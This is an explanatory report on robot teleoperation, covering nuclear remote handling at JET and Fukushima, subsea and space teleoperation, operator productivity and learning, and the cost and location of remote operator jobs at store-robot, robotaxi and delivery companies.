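Nuclear workers use remote hands over much shorter distances. In a *hot cell*, a shielded room for radioactive material, they usually still use mechanically linked arms like the early ones Goertz built. *Remote Handling at JET* (Owen and Skilton, 2017) explains that the industry prefers these to electric arms because they are safe without power and withstand a lot of radiation.

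The Joint European Torus (JET), a ring-shaped fusion reactor in Oxfordshire, was too large for mechanical linkages, so its operators use MASCOT, an electric manipulator with two arms that can each carry up to 20 kilograms. A jointed boom about 12 metres long carries MASCOT through a port and around the inside of the ring. The operator moves a matching pair of arms in a control room and feels the forces on the robot. The control room is in the same building and wired to the machine, so JET shows how well remote handling can work when there is almost no delay.

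Remote operators at the JET fusion reactor weld, cut, replace wall tiles and collect dust. They once replaced the whole divertor, the part of the reactor that removes heat and waste gas, without anyone going inside. *Remote Handling Operator Training at JET* (Collins, Wilkinson and Thomas, 2013) reports more than 21,500 hours of such work over 16 years. Experiments at JET have since ended, and the operators are taking the reactor apart. According to World Nuclear News' *Remote handling upgrades to aid decommissioning of JET*, they had to retrieve 60 samples first and will eventually remove more than 4,000 tiles and components, some weighing several hundred kilograms.

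JET's engineers made this possible by preparing everything the robot touches. They designed the reactor for remote maintenance from the start. For every type of tile, they built a tool that locks into MASCOT's gripper, so that an operator who follows the instructions can't drop the tile. World Nuclear News' *Twin robots practice rescuing each other in fusion machine* reports more than 900 special tools. Planners try out each task in virtual reality and on a full-size copy of the reactor, then write it up as an electronic flow chart. Operators have to confirm each step before starting the next.

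Running the machine takes a shift of five people. One controls MASCOT, two control its boom and a second boom that brings parts and tools, and an engineer and a deputy manage the work. Three more people help part-time with loading. In the terms used for commercial robots, this is a fan-out of one fifth, with five operators for one manipulator. To run it 16 hours a day, six days a week, during the 2012 shutdown, JET trained 19 people. Only about one trainee in three becomes good enough to lead the hardest tasks, and getting there can take two years.

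JET's engineers also had to make sure a broken robot could not get stuck inside. Most of the main boom's joints have two motors. Either can move the joint alone, and together they can overpower a stuck brake. If both fail, the team can disconnect the joints remotely and drag the boom out. Operators have also practised using one MASCOT to rescue another. These precautions are expensive, but Owen and Skilton put the cost of a stoppage at hundreds of thousands of pounds a day.

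### Melted fuel at Fukushima

In 2011, the fuel in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, melted and mixed with the surrounding metal. About 880 tonnes of this debris remain. Radiation prevents people from going near it, and the reactors weren't designed for robots. Engineers also don't know exactly what the inside looks like, so they can't rehearse the task as JET's team does.

TEPCO, the plant's owner, chose reactor 2 for the first attempts because it was less damaged than the others. One early robot, shaped like a scorpion, failed to reach the area under the reactor vessel, Nuclear Engineering International reports. For the retrieval, engineers developed a 22-metre robot arm with 18 axes. The project began in 2017, according to *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026) by IRID, the Japanese institute in charge of the research. The arm was built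 in Britain, based on technology for maintaining fusion reactors, and arrived in Japan in July 2021. TEPCO had planned to start retrieval that year. After three postponements, it decided to begin with a simpler device that extends like a fishing rod, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

That attempt also started badly. On 22 August 2024, workers noticed that five of the pipes for pushing the device into the reactor were in the wrong order. They reached their limit for radiation exposure before they could correct the mistake, according to ABC News' *A robot's attempt to get a sample of the melted nuclear fuel*. The error was in manual work that people still had to do beside the robot. The operation resumed on 10 September, but then images from the camera at the device's tip stopped reaching the control room properly. Replacing the camera took until 24 October, according to JAIF, the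 Japanese nuclear industry's association. The device reached the debris on 30 October.

A second attempt in April 2025 retrieved a piece 5 millimetres long that weighed about 0.187 grams, according to *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (2025), by Japan's industry ministry (METI). Together, the two attempts retrieved about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the debris.

The large arm reached the plant in April 2026. It has to pass through an opening with only 10 to 20 millimetres of clearance. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) reports that during the final checks in July, the brake on one joint would not release, even when technicians raised the voltage and shook the motor, so the motor needed replacing. Earlier tests had shown that the arm's cameras withstood less radiation than their manufacturer had promised. TEPCO switched to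 another type, but these will not last for the whole job either, so a smaller two-armed manipulator will have to swap them out partway through.

The operators move the large arm by using a mouse to run programs that engineers have already tested on full-size copies of the opening, and they check its position in a virtual model. This form of shared control addresses the risk of collision rather than delay, since a person guiding 4.6 tonnes of machinery by hand through such a narrow gap could easily hit the wall. Tests showed that operators could also use the programs to bring the arm back with none of its cameras working. They control the small manipulator, which changes tools and packs samples, manually.

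TEPCO began inserting the arm on 2 October 2026, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). The arm will first cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water. The company expects to collect several grams of debris next year. World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris removal from Fukushima reactors delayed* reports that TEPCO has postponed full-scale removal from the early 2030s to 2037 at the earliest.

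Remote work at the same plant goes much better when the object is intact. Spent fuel assemblies are four metres long and very radioactive, but they all have a known shape. Operators in a separate building use an underwater crane to lift them one by one into a protective container, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

### Underwater vehicles piloted from shore

Most robots that do heavy work on the seabed are connected to a ship by a cable, which carries power, commands and video. The pilots usually sit on the ship. A large vehicle that works around the clock typically needs about six people on the ship, three for each twelve-hour shift. Contractors such as Oceaneering and Fugro now also have control centres on land, from which pilots operate vehicles far out at sea.

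The cable adds almost no delay, so the link between ship and shore determines what a pilot on land can do. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, 36,000 kilometres up, takes at least 240 milliseconds to get from pilot to ship, and the picture takes as long to come back. Satellites in low orbit reduce the round trip to well under 100 milliseconds. Some offshore oil platforms have fibre to the mainland, which is better still. At Snorre B, a Norwegian platform, the contractor IKM Subsea has used pilots in the town of Bryne to control a vehicle that stays underwater for long periods.

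Underwater work suits remote pilots because engineers had already simplified it for pilots on ships. Software holds the vehicle's depth and heading, and often its position, so the vehicle doesn't drift while the pilot waits for a picture. Many valves have standard sockets that fit a vehicle's turning tool, so the pilot only has to dock the tool.

Moving the pilot ashore doesn't free the whole crew. Pilots on a ship usually also repair the vehicle's hydraulics, thrusters and cable, just as JET's operators maintain their own machines. Someone at sea still has to make those repairs, launch the vehicle and bring it back up. A vehicle that stays on the seabed reduces this work more than a control room ashore does, because it needs fewer launches.

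### Robots on the ground, astronauts in orbit

In 2002, Marescaux and colleagues thought surgeons could not yet operate remotely on patients in space stations, because the only connection was by satellite and the delay was too long. In February 2024, surgeons in Lincoln, Nebraska, controlled spaceMIRA, a small surgical robot made by Virtual Incision, aboard the International Space Station. They successfully cut stretched rubber bands that stood in for tissue, with a delay of between half and three-quarters of a second. Unlike living tissue, the bands could not bleed or move during the delay.

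Space agencies have done more experiments in the opposite direction, with an astronaut on the station and a robot on the ground. They want astronauts orbiting the Moon or Mars to control robots on the surface. In the German-Russian experiment Kontur-2 in 2015, cosmonauts used a force-feedback joystick to move a robot at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. A direct radio link kept the delay to a few hundredths of a second, but it worked only for minutes at a time, while the station passed overhead.

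Relay satellites keep the connection open for longer but add delay. In September 2015, the Danish astronaut Andreas Mogensen used them to control a rover in the Netherlands for the European Space Agency (ESA). He had to put a metal peg into a hole about a sixth of a millimetre wider, with a round-trip delay of around 0.8 seconds. He felt the contact forces through a joystick. His first attempt took about 45 minutes and his second about ten. Direct control of a fine task is therefore possible at this delay, at least if the parts are fixed and the operator has time to work slowly.

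Astronauts have too little time to control a robot's every movement, so designers have increasingly left the movements to the robot. In DLR and ESA's experiments with the humanoid robot Rollin' Justin in 2017 and 2018, astronauts chose actions from a menu on a tablet. The robot then planned how to move its arms to inspect or service a solar panel, using its programmers' models of the panel and of the actions required. In the agencies' later project, Surface Avatar, an astronaut can give a robot a whole task, or take over its arm with a joystick when the menu doesn't contain the right action. In July 2025, the American astronaut Jonny Kim used the system to direct a team of robots at a DLR site near Munich.

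### What cheap commercial robots can copy

Prepared tools are probably the easiest thing to copy. A company can design a robot for one class of objects, as Telexistence did for drinks, or put standard handles on the things the robot has to move. This helps much less with repairs to old or broken equipment, where the operator may face a bent part or a jammed screw that no one planned for.

Rehearsal is more worthwhile when many sites are alike. A chain with 300 similar stores can practise a task once and repeat it in every store, while JET's planners could use their preparation on only one reactor. Private homes and repair jobs vary too much for detailed scripts, so operators there need general skill and will be slower than the surgeons and nuclear technicians who know every step in advance.

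A reserved line for each robot would cost too much for most commercial work. An operating company can have its robots share one line between its office and a data centre near them, but the last stretch to each robot will often be a shop's ordinary broadband or Wi-Fi. The robot's work must therefore be safe to stop at any moment, which surgery is not, because the picture may freeze in the middle of a cut.

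Skilled people on site are the hardest to do without. The hospitals in the Chinese trial had a surgeon in the room, and ships keep technicians on board. A shop has neither, but its staff can restart a stuck robot or pick up the can themselves. Failures are therefore easy to recover from, so a store robot can manage without JET's duplicate motors and rescue drills. In an unstaffed warehouse or electrical substation, a robot that falls over stays there until a technician arrives or a second robot picks it up.

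## How productive remote operators are and how they learn

A company that hires remote operators for ordinary jobs has to compare them with a person on site, unlike a fusion laboratory, which can accept slow remote work because nobody may enter the reactor. The comparison starts with the task-time ratio, which is the time a task takes remotely divided by the time it takes on site. In the experiments in the table below, the ratio ranges from about 2 for an excavator to 18 for a walking humanoid.

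### Measuring the ratio

Experimenters measure the ratio by having the same people do the same task both ways, several times, and dividing one average by the other. Keeping everything else equal is harder. In the 1980s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and a Japanese nuclear fuel corporation compared three manipulators. They built identical test stands in both countries, supplied the same hand tools and exchanged videotapes of the procedure, as Kring, Schrock and colleagues report in *Results of the Manipulator Test Test Stand Study* (1989). The two groups still differed in skill, so every operator took a separate skill test, and the analysts used the scores to correct the times.

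The result also depends on what the person on site is using. Nuclear workers often reach into a sealed box through several layers of gloves and look through tinted glass. Lopez Pulgarin, Tokatli and colleagues used this setup as the baseline in *Assessing tele-manipulation systems using task performance for glovebox operations*, in which nuclear workers searched for simulated contamination with a probe. The workers did significantly worse with a robot arm than even with the gloves. In the Chinese telesurgery trial, by contrast, the local surgeons also used a robot, so the trial showed the effect of distance but not of replacing hands with a machine.

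### Ratios from hot cells to humanoids

Tasks took six to ten times as long with Goertz's paired arms as with bare hands. Decades later, five students at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a robot arm in another room, which they saw only through three television cameras. Hannaford and Wood, in *Performance Evaluation of a 6 Axis High Fidelity Generalized Force Reflecting Teleoperator*, timed them putting pegs in holes, plugging in electrical connectors and moving blocks attached with velcro.

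Japan has a long record of comparing remote and ordinary operation of the same machine. Contractors there first used remote-controlled machinery in 1969, for emergency work on the Joganji River. They developed the method much further from 1993 while clearing debris at Unzen, an erupting volcano, and have since used it at nearly 200 sites. In *Factors Leading to Reduced Construction Productivity in Unmanned Construction*, Yamauchi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested four excavator drivers who had 20 to 44 years' experience but had never worked remotely. Each drove to a work point, moved a 100-kilogram object there and back, and returned.

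Three experiments from 2026 used newer machines. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*, people moved an eye-surgery instrument by hand and through a robot. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues used a two-armed robot whose control arms gently push the operator away from movements that a trained model associates with failure. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues took a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, to a building site. The operator sat in a chair, moved the robot's arms and hands with their own, and used foot pedals to make it walk.

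| Task | On the spot | Remote | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excavator moving an object | 179 s | 389 s | 2.2 | Yamauchi and colleagues |
| Eye-surgery instrument, fourth trial | 37 s | 111 s | 3.0 | *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* |
| Humanoid painting with a roller | 47 s | 149 s | 3.2 | Ali Pour and colleagues |
| Two-armed robot picking up a pen | 7 s | 31 s | 4.4 | Zhou and colleagues |
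| Camera-based arm with force feedback | 14 s | 63 s | 4.5 | Hannaford and Wood |
| Same arm without force feedback | 14 s | 92 s | 6.6 | Hannaford and Wood |
| Humanoid carrying a tool 4 metres | 4 s | 72 s | 18 | Ali Pour and colleagues |

The excavator probably has the lowest ratio because its driver works through a machine whether on site or remote. The humanoid has the highest because a person can carry a tool across a site with almost no effort, while the robot has to walk, turn and reposition itself before it can grasp or release anything. Painting needs little walking. Only two operators tried the humanoid, so both of its ratios are rough.

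Some of these figures are worse when failures are counted. The humanoid painted successfully in 80% of attempts, mostly failing when it lost its grip on the roller. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and the operator tries again, each finished job takes an average of 186 seconds (149 / 0.8), and the ratio rises from 3.2 to 4. Hannaford and Wood left a fourth task, twisting and locking a connector, out of their average because it took about twice as long as the others and the students often couldn't finish it.

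### What the operator loses

A remote operator usually has no sense of touch, little sense of depth and a narrow view, and can't feel the machine tilt. They also can't walk round the object to see it from behind. Yamauchi and colleagues measured the effects of several of these losses separately by changing one part of the excavator driver's surroundings at a time. The effects below are percentages of the time each driver needed in the cab.

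| Change | Effect on task time |
|---|---|
| Camera pictures instead of a direct view | +33 to +94 |
| Seat outside the machine, without its tilt, vibration and noise | −2 to +10 |
| Monitors instead of a headset showing the same pictures | −10 to +11 |
| Joystick unit instead of excavator levers | +23 to +105 |

The view and the controls account for nearly all the lost time. Companies can fix the controls cheaply by giving the operator a copy of the machine's seat and levers. Tilt and vibration may matter more on rough ground or when breaking rock.

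Virtual reality restores part of the view that operators lose by working remotely. In *PUPPET* (2026), 30 people controlled a mobile robot that had an arm. After practice, the task took them 69 seconds with a headset, 95 with a flat screen and 72 in person, but ten of the 30 were no faster with the headset than with the screen. The headset changes several things at once, including depth perception and the ability to look around by turning the head, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

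*Human factors in telemanipulation* reviewed decades of experiments, many from Oak Ridge, and found that the benefit of a stereoscopic picture tends to fade with practice. Shadows, perspective and overlapping objects also show distance, and an operator with a responsive arm can nudge an object to find out where it is. Stereo helps more in cluttered or unpredictable scenes. The cameras' position matters little as long as they show the hands from a fairly natural angle.

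Remote operators can't walk round an object, which occasionally causes long delays. Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Where to improve in human-in-the-loop tele-operated maintenance?*, analysed video of operators at the JET fusion reactor installing 50 wall tiles. Problems such as stuck bolts and misplaced tiles took up 30% of the time. In the two longest delays, of 13 and 28 minutes, a tile needed only a slight adjustment to its mounting, but the operators had great trouble finding that out. A second operator aims and zooms the cameras. The researchers believe that this person's speed strongly affects the first operator's, but they did not measure the effect.

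Force feedback mainly helps when parts have to fit together. In Hannaford and Wood's experiment, it cut the average time by about 30% and reduced errors from 3.0 to 1.1 per repetition. Almost all the gain came from tight fits. Inserting a peg took 11 seconds instead of 31, while moving it through empty space took 32 seconds with or without feedback. Handling the velcro blocks took longer with feedback, 83 seconds instead of 72. The students finished all their trials in one control mode before starting the next, so practice may have distorted the comparison.

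Other experiments found that feedback improved operators' care more than their speed. In *The Implications of Force Reflection for Teleoperation in Space*, Draper, Herndon and Moore gave six qualified operators 15 sessions each. The operators made fewer errors and pressed less hard on the parts when they had force feedback. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026), simpler contact signals had no detectable effect on how long 32 operators took, although the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. These operators were also poor judges of what helped them. Only 19 of the 32 were faster with the type of feedback they ranked most effective than with the type they ranked least effective.

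Even with perfect sensory feedback, a remote operator would still be slowed by the robot's arm. Draper describes an experiment in which people did a task by hand, by hand while watching it on television, and with a manipulator while watching it on television. Using the manipulator slowed them far more than watching on television did. People correct their hand movements several times a second, but the control arms of the time were heavy and stiff, and their users corrected more slowly. This is consistent with the excavator results, because those drivers used the same digging arm throughout.

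Shared control avoids some of these losses by letting software do the fine movement. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), 16 people took 48 seconds to pick up and place a rock with a joystick, and 18 seconds when the system used their gaze to help direct a partly automatic arm. Most of the time saved was in grasping, which fell from 28 seconds to 7. A company can get this gain only for movements that its robots can already make.

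### How operators learn

Beginners can do simple remote work within a few hours. Hannaford and Wood's students practiced for two to four hours. Participants in PUPPET took 148 seconds on their first attempt with the headset, about twice as long as on later attempts.

Practice usually brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. The *power law of practice*, which Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom documented for many skills in 1981, describes this pattern:

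*T*ₙ = *T*ₘᵢₙ + (*T*₁ − *T*ₘᵢₙ) × *n*^(−*a*)

*T*ₙ is the time for the *n*th attempt, *T*ₘᵢₙ is the shortest time the equipment allows, and *a* sets the speed of learning. Suppose a task takes 20 seconds by hand and 120 seconds on the first remote attempt, and the robot needs at least 40. With *a* = 0.32, every doubling of the number of attempts cuts the avoidable time (the time beyond 40 seconds) by a fifth.

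| Attempt | Time | Task-time ratio | Total practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 s | 6.0 | 2 minutes |
| 16 | 73 s | 3.6 | 23 minutes |
| 128 | 57 s | 2.8 | 2.3 hours |
| 1,024 | 49 s | 2.4 | 15 hours |

In this invented example, the operator makes most of the possible progress in an afternoon. Further training can't bring the ratio below 2, so the company needs a better robot or interface to lower it further.

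In the eye-surgery experiment, the extra time participants needed with the robot rather than by hand shrank by about 27 seconds with each trial. They used fewer separate movements as they practised, but in the fourth trial they still made 58, compared with about 17 by hand. With the robot, the instrument moved at about a quarter of its speed by hand, and this difference did not detectably shrink.

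JET's operators learned for much longer. When nothing went wrong, an operator with 33 months' experience took 164 seconds to install a tile, one with 12 months took 163, and one with two months took 240. These times would fit operators improving quickly and then levelling off within a year, but with only three people, the difference could also be talent. Experience may matter most when something does go wrong, since the four longest delays all occurred while a trainee was at the controls.

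Operators differ greatly in how much remote work slows them down. Two of the four excavator drivers took about 1.6 times as long remotely as in the cab, and one took 3.1 times as long. That driver had 30 years' experience, more than either of the two fastest. *Research on Operator's Mastery of Unmanned Construction* (Moteki, Fujino and Nishiyama) compared three groups over five rounds: beginners, drivers experienced only in the cab, and drivers experienced in remote work. Times fell mostly after the second round, and almost entirely in grasping and placing objects, where the operator has to judge depth from a screen. The two experienced groups improved differently, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Skill from the cab therefore seems to carry over only in part, though each group had just three people.

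How well an operator's skill transfers between robots probably depends on the controls. If a robot copies the operator's arm movements, the operator can use much the same habits on another robot of that kind. Steering with a joystick that sets the gripper's speed has to be learned separately. Operators will also need time to get used to differences in reach and response.

Video-game experience may help, but the evidence is indirect. James Rosser and colleagues reported in 2007 that surgeons who had played for more than three hours a week were 27% faster and made 37% fewer errors in keyhole-surgery drills. That may be because people with good hand-eye coordination enjoy games more. Of the two people who operated the humanoid, the one used to virtual reality was slower at painting by hand (53 seconds against 40) but faster with the robot (129 against 169).

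### Fatigue, sickness and attention

Direct control is tiring. At Oak Ridge, one person could operate a manipulator continuously for four hours, but Draper recommends a limit of two hours, with a second qualified operator to take over. A company that follows this advice needs either more operators or other work for its operators to do between turns.

Headsets make some people ill. One of Yamauchi's drivers felt too unwell to complete any runs with a headset in the moving cab, and another completed only one. Both could wear it in a fixed seat outside the machine. This may have been because in the cab they felt the machine move while watching delayed camera images. A remote operator sees movement without feeling it, which can also cause nausea.

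Operators who only watch for problems tire in a different way. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after half an hour. Operators don't have to watch like this if the robot calls for help, but they then have to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly. Zhenji Lu and colleagues (2017) showed 34 people short clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the positions of the cars. Accuracy on positions stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, while estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A shelf with one fallen can is simpler than a road, but an operator may need longer to understand the scene if the robot has dropped something out of view. If the recovery itself takes 20 seconds, ten seconds of looking lengthens the call by half.

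### When a remote worker is cheaper

A slow remote worker can still be cheaper if the pay is low enough. Let *r* be the task-time ratio, *w* the hourly cost of a worker on site, *v* the hourly cost of a remote operator, and *c* the cost of the robot for each hour it works. A job that takes an hour on site occupies both the operator and the robot for *r* hours, so remote work is cheaper when

*r* × (*v* + *c*) < *w*

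The robot in this example costs about $71,000, the price that Ni (2026), in *Humanoid robots in China*, gives for a humanoid with extra features. The other inputs are assumptions:

- The operator costs $6 an hour, including equipment, the connection and supervision.
- The robot lasts three years and then has no value.
- It works either one shift (2,000 hours a year, so *c* is about $12) or three shifts (6,000 hours, so *c* is about $4).
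- It needs no repairs, no failed attempts have to be repeated, and nobody on site has to help it.

The table shows how much an on-site worker must cost per hour before the remote operator becomes cheaper, with the wage gap (*w* / *v*) in brackets.

| Task-time ratio | Robot works one shift | Robot works three shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $27 (4.5 times) | $15 (2.5 times) |
| 3 | $54 (9 times) | $30 (5 times) |
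| 8 | $144 (24 times) | $80 (13 times) |

At a ratio of 1.5, remote work can compete with fairly ordinary wages. At 3, the robot has to work day and night or cost much less. At 8, remote work makes sense only where the alternative is hiring a costly specialist or putting a person in danger.

Low pay for operators cannot make up for slow work. With the robot on one shift, remote operation would be cheaper, even with an unpaid operator, only if an on-site worker cost more than $18, $36 or $96 an hour at the three ratios. If the robot cost a third as much, the one-shift figures would fall to those for three shifts. Running a robot for three shifts is difficult because humanoid batteries often last only a few hours, and the motors of Ali Pour's robot overheated in long sessions.

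Ni quotes the president of a Chinese robot maker saying that factories will pay ¥200,000 to ¥300,000, or two to three years' wages, for a humanoid that does the work of someone earning ¥100,000 a year. But a teleoperated robot with a ratio of 1.5 does only two-thirds of a worker's output per shift, so it saves at most ¥67,000 a year. At the higher price, it takes four and a half years to pay for itself, even before counting the operator's wages. The Tokyo stores avoid most of the operator cost because their robots seldom need an operator.

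## Where the operators work, what they do and what they earn

So far, few companies hire operators abroad, even though they are cheap. The two largest groups known to work across a border, the store robot operators in Manila and half of Waymo's remote assistants, are both in the Philippines. Most other operators work in the same country as their machines.

| Employer and machine | Where the operators are | Number | Pay | Control | Crosses a border? |
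|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astro Robotics, store robots in Japan | Manila | about 60 | $250–315 a month | direct, after failures | yes |
| Waymo, robotaxis | Philippines, Arizona, Michigan | about 70 on duty | – | remote assistance | half |
| Kiwibot, delivery robots in the US (2019) | Colombia | – | under $2 an hour | shared | yes |
| Aktoria, its customers' robots | US, India, Mexico | – | – | direct | probably |
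| Tesla, robotaxis | Texas, California | – | – | remote assistance, direct up to 10 mph | no |
| Plus One Robotics, warehouse arms | Texas | – | – | shared | no |
| 1X, home humanoid | California | – | – | direct | no |
| BuilderX's customers, excavators | same country as the machine | – | – | direct | no |

A dash means that there is no reliable public figure.

### Store robots run from Manila

The operators in Manila spend most of a shift without a headset on, and much of their work is that of a dispatcher. When Telexistence first recruited there, it listed their duties in its job advertisement, *VR Operator*. They check that every robot is running, watch the stock of drinks and tell a robot to restock when a shelf runs low. They also clear restocking errors in virtual reality, pass hardware and software faults to the repair team, and suggest improvements.

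Telexistence looked for people with experience in business process outsourcing (BPO), the Philippine industry of call centres and back offices, and told applicants to "stop applying for another boring BPO job". Astro Robotics, which now employs the operators, also counts that experience as an advantage. In its advertisement *Robot Operator*, from 2025 or later, Astro Robotics asks for a college degree, good English, and a willingness to work shifts and weekends at an office in Pasay, Metro Manila. New graduates may apply. The starting pay is 19,800 pesos a month, or about $340 at 58 pesos to the dollar.

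That is more than the $250 to $315 that Rest of World reported in October 2025. Outsource Accelerator describes that lower range as about what a call-centre agent earns. Pay may have risen since, or the workers may have told the reporter their take-home pay.

The reported wages of $250 to $315 a month work out to $1.44 to $1.82 an hour for a 40-hour week. Tokyo's minimum wage was then 1,226 yen an hour, about $8. With 60 operators for 300 stores, the reported wages come to $50 to $63 per store per month, compared with about $280 at Tokyo's minimum wage. Hiring in Manila therefore saves each store roughly $220 a month before office and management costs. That is less than a shop assistant's wages for one hour a day. Astro's founder, Juan Paolo Villonco, says another reason for hiring in Manila is that it is hard to find anyone in Japan who will stack shelves.

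The number of stores may soon grow a great deal. The convenience-store chain FamilyMart will install the robots across Japan from January 2027, according to Telexistence's press release *AIロボット「TX GHOST」を全国のファミリーマート店舗へ2027年1月から本格導入開始* (2026). Each robot can shelve up to 1,800 drinks a day, and trial stores cut their restocking work by about 70%. FamilyMart's press office said the robots would go to stores that want one, as reported in J-CAST ニュース's *ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で* (2026). Telexistence is also running a pilot in some 7-Eleven stores in Tokyo.

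It is unclear how many stores will want the robot. Master Blaster (2026), in *FamilyMart’s “physical AI” robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan*, points out that a person still has to fill the shelf from which the robot takes the drinks, and could fill the fridge instead. The article also includes anonymous online comments. One commenter who had worked beside the robot found it unreliable and had to use a tablet or phone to get help each time it failed. Another, who claims to own two FamilyMart stores, puts the installation cost at 1.2 million yen, about $8,000. If that is right, installing the robot costs more than the store's share of the Manila wages over ten years.

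FamilyMart has around 16,000 stores in Japan. If all of them used the robot and there was still one operator for every five stores, Astro would need 3,200 operators. The actual number will probably be much lower. Telexistence says its operators will still help with unforeseen problems but expects the robots to need them less over time. It did not say where the operators for the new stores will work.

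### Robotaxi assistants

In a letter to Senator Markey, Waymo reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, so Waymo and its contractors probably employed about 300 assistants, some 150 of them in the Philippines. Waymo served six cities then and 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The workforce may have grown more slowly than the fleet, because Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile than they used to.

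The assistants in the Philippines work in two cities for outside contractors, under Waymo's supervision. They need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English. Their simplest task is to look at the cabin camera and report whether the car is empty or dirty. For harder requests, they suggest a path around an obstacle. Assistants receive only the kinds of request they have passed a test for.

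Waymo keeps the most complex work in the United States. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), an American team talks to the police and to passengers after a collision and arranges towing. The same team has the only tool that comes close to remote driving, which can prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to roll onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. When Waymo wrote to the senator, it had never used the tool outside training.

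Tesla's operators are all its own employees and work in Austin and Palo Alto. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, restart its systems or change its route. As a last resort, they may drive it remotely, but they can take over only when it is stationary. Tesla prefers applicants who have already worked in ride-hailing or other driving jobs and know the local traffic rules.

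Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also use assistants in the United States for their American vehicles. Delay is a good reason for Tesla to keep its operators nearby, but it doesn't explain the choice of these five companies, whose assistants only give advice, as Waymo's do. One likely reason is that a company with few assistants would spend more on a second office abroad than it would save. May Mobility, for example, has "a relatively small number" of assistants, who work at its headquarters in Ann Arbor. The jobs are also rather different from those in Manila. Aurora's assistants can receive bonuses and shares in the company, and May Mobility prefers applicants with a relevant degree. None of the seven companies disclosed wages.

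Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, questions whether Waymo's assistants only advise. He argues that a person who supplies even one input that the car needs may count as a driver. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he suggests that a Waymo car asking for help could be said to drop for some tens of seconds from Level 4 automation, where the machine is fully responsible for the driving, to Level 2, where a person has to supervise it. Waymo replies that the car can reject any suggestion, and gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The example shows that the car checks for collisions, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when the assistant misreads a scene and the car accepts the answer.

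### Delivery robots

Companies with small delivery robots used operators abroad before robotaxi companies did. In 2019, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that people in Colombia were guiding Kiwibot's food-delivery robots around Berkeley, California, for less than $2 an hour, which was above the Colombian minimum wage. Kiwibot's founders are Colombian, so they knew where to recruit.

The operators marked the next points on the robot's route every five to ten seconds, and the robot drove to them by itself. The instructions were far enough apart that the communication delay to Colombia hardly mattered.

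Starship, founded in Estonia, used operators there to help robots on pavements in Britain and the United States. Coco started in Los Angeles with remote operators, some of them students, steering its robots, and has since used recordings of those trips to develop software that drives the robots. Serve Robotics, also in Los Angeles, started with operators who often helped its robots cross roads, and has moved towards robots that cross by themselves. Since the early reports from Colombia, the typical operator's job in this business has changed from guiding one journey after another to helping when a robot is stuck. As the hours of work have fallen, so have the savings from low wages.

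### Operators for hire

A robot maker that needs help for only an hour a day can't easily employ someone, at home or abroad. Aktoria Robotics, the San Francisco startup behind "Human as API", plans to solve this by sharing trained operators among many customers. Jaskaran Singh Walia and Shreenabh Agrawal, who worked on robotics and machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, founded it in 2026 with backing from the startup investor Y Combinator. The company operates in the United States, India and Mexico.

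Aktoria claims that its customers save at least 50% compared with employing their own operators. International Business Times notes that nobody has independently verified this figure. It is plausible, since wages in India and Mexico are low and a shared operator spends less time waiting for a call. But the comparison is with customers' own remote operators, so it doesn't show that a robot with an Aktoria operator is cheaper than a person on site.

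The company's three countries suit different work. Mexico City is about 3,000 kilometres from San Francisco, as far as Manila is from Tokyo, so a signal through fibre takes at least 30 milliseconds to make the round trip. Bengaluru, in southern India, is about 14,000 kilometres away, which raises the minimum to 140 milliseconds. Operators in Mexico could probably control an American robot's gripper directly without much loss of speed, while those in India would do better with requests that need a decision and a click. India's advantage is that its working day covers the American night.

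### Warehouses and homes

The operator jobs that would be easiest to move abroad have mostly not moved. Plus One Robotics, in San Antonio, Texas, supplies software for robot arms that sort parcels. When the software can't tell two parcels apart, an operator marks the one to pick. This takes a few seconds and needs neither a headset nor a fast connection, so a person in Manila could do it as well as one in Texas. However, these short tasks add up to few hours of work, and a company that employs few operators saves little by moving their jobs abroad.

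Phantom Auto tried a more labour-intensive version, in which people remotely drove forklifts in distant warehouses. Each moving forklift still needed its own driver. The company shut down in 2024 after failing to raise more money.

Household robots could create a stronger reason to hire abroad. In October 2025, the California company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid that costs $20,000 or rents for $499 a month. When NEO can't do a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee sees through its cameras and controls it with a headset. The owner has to approve the session, and can blur people in the picture and put rooms off limits. IO-AI Tech, a Shenzhen company that WIRED covered in June 2026, also works on remote control of humanoids.

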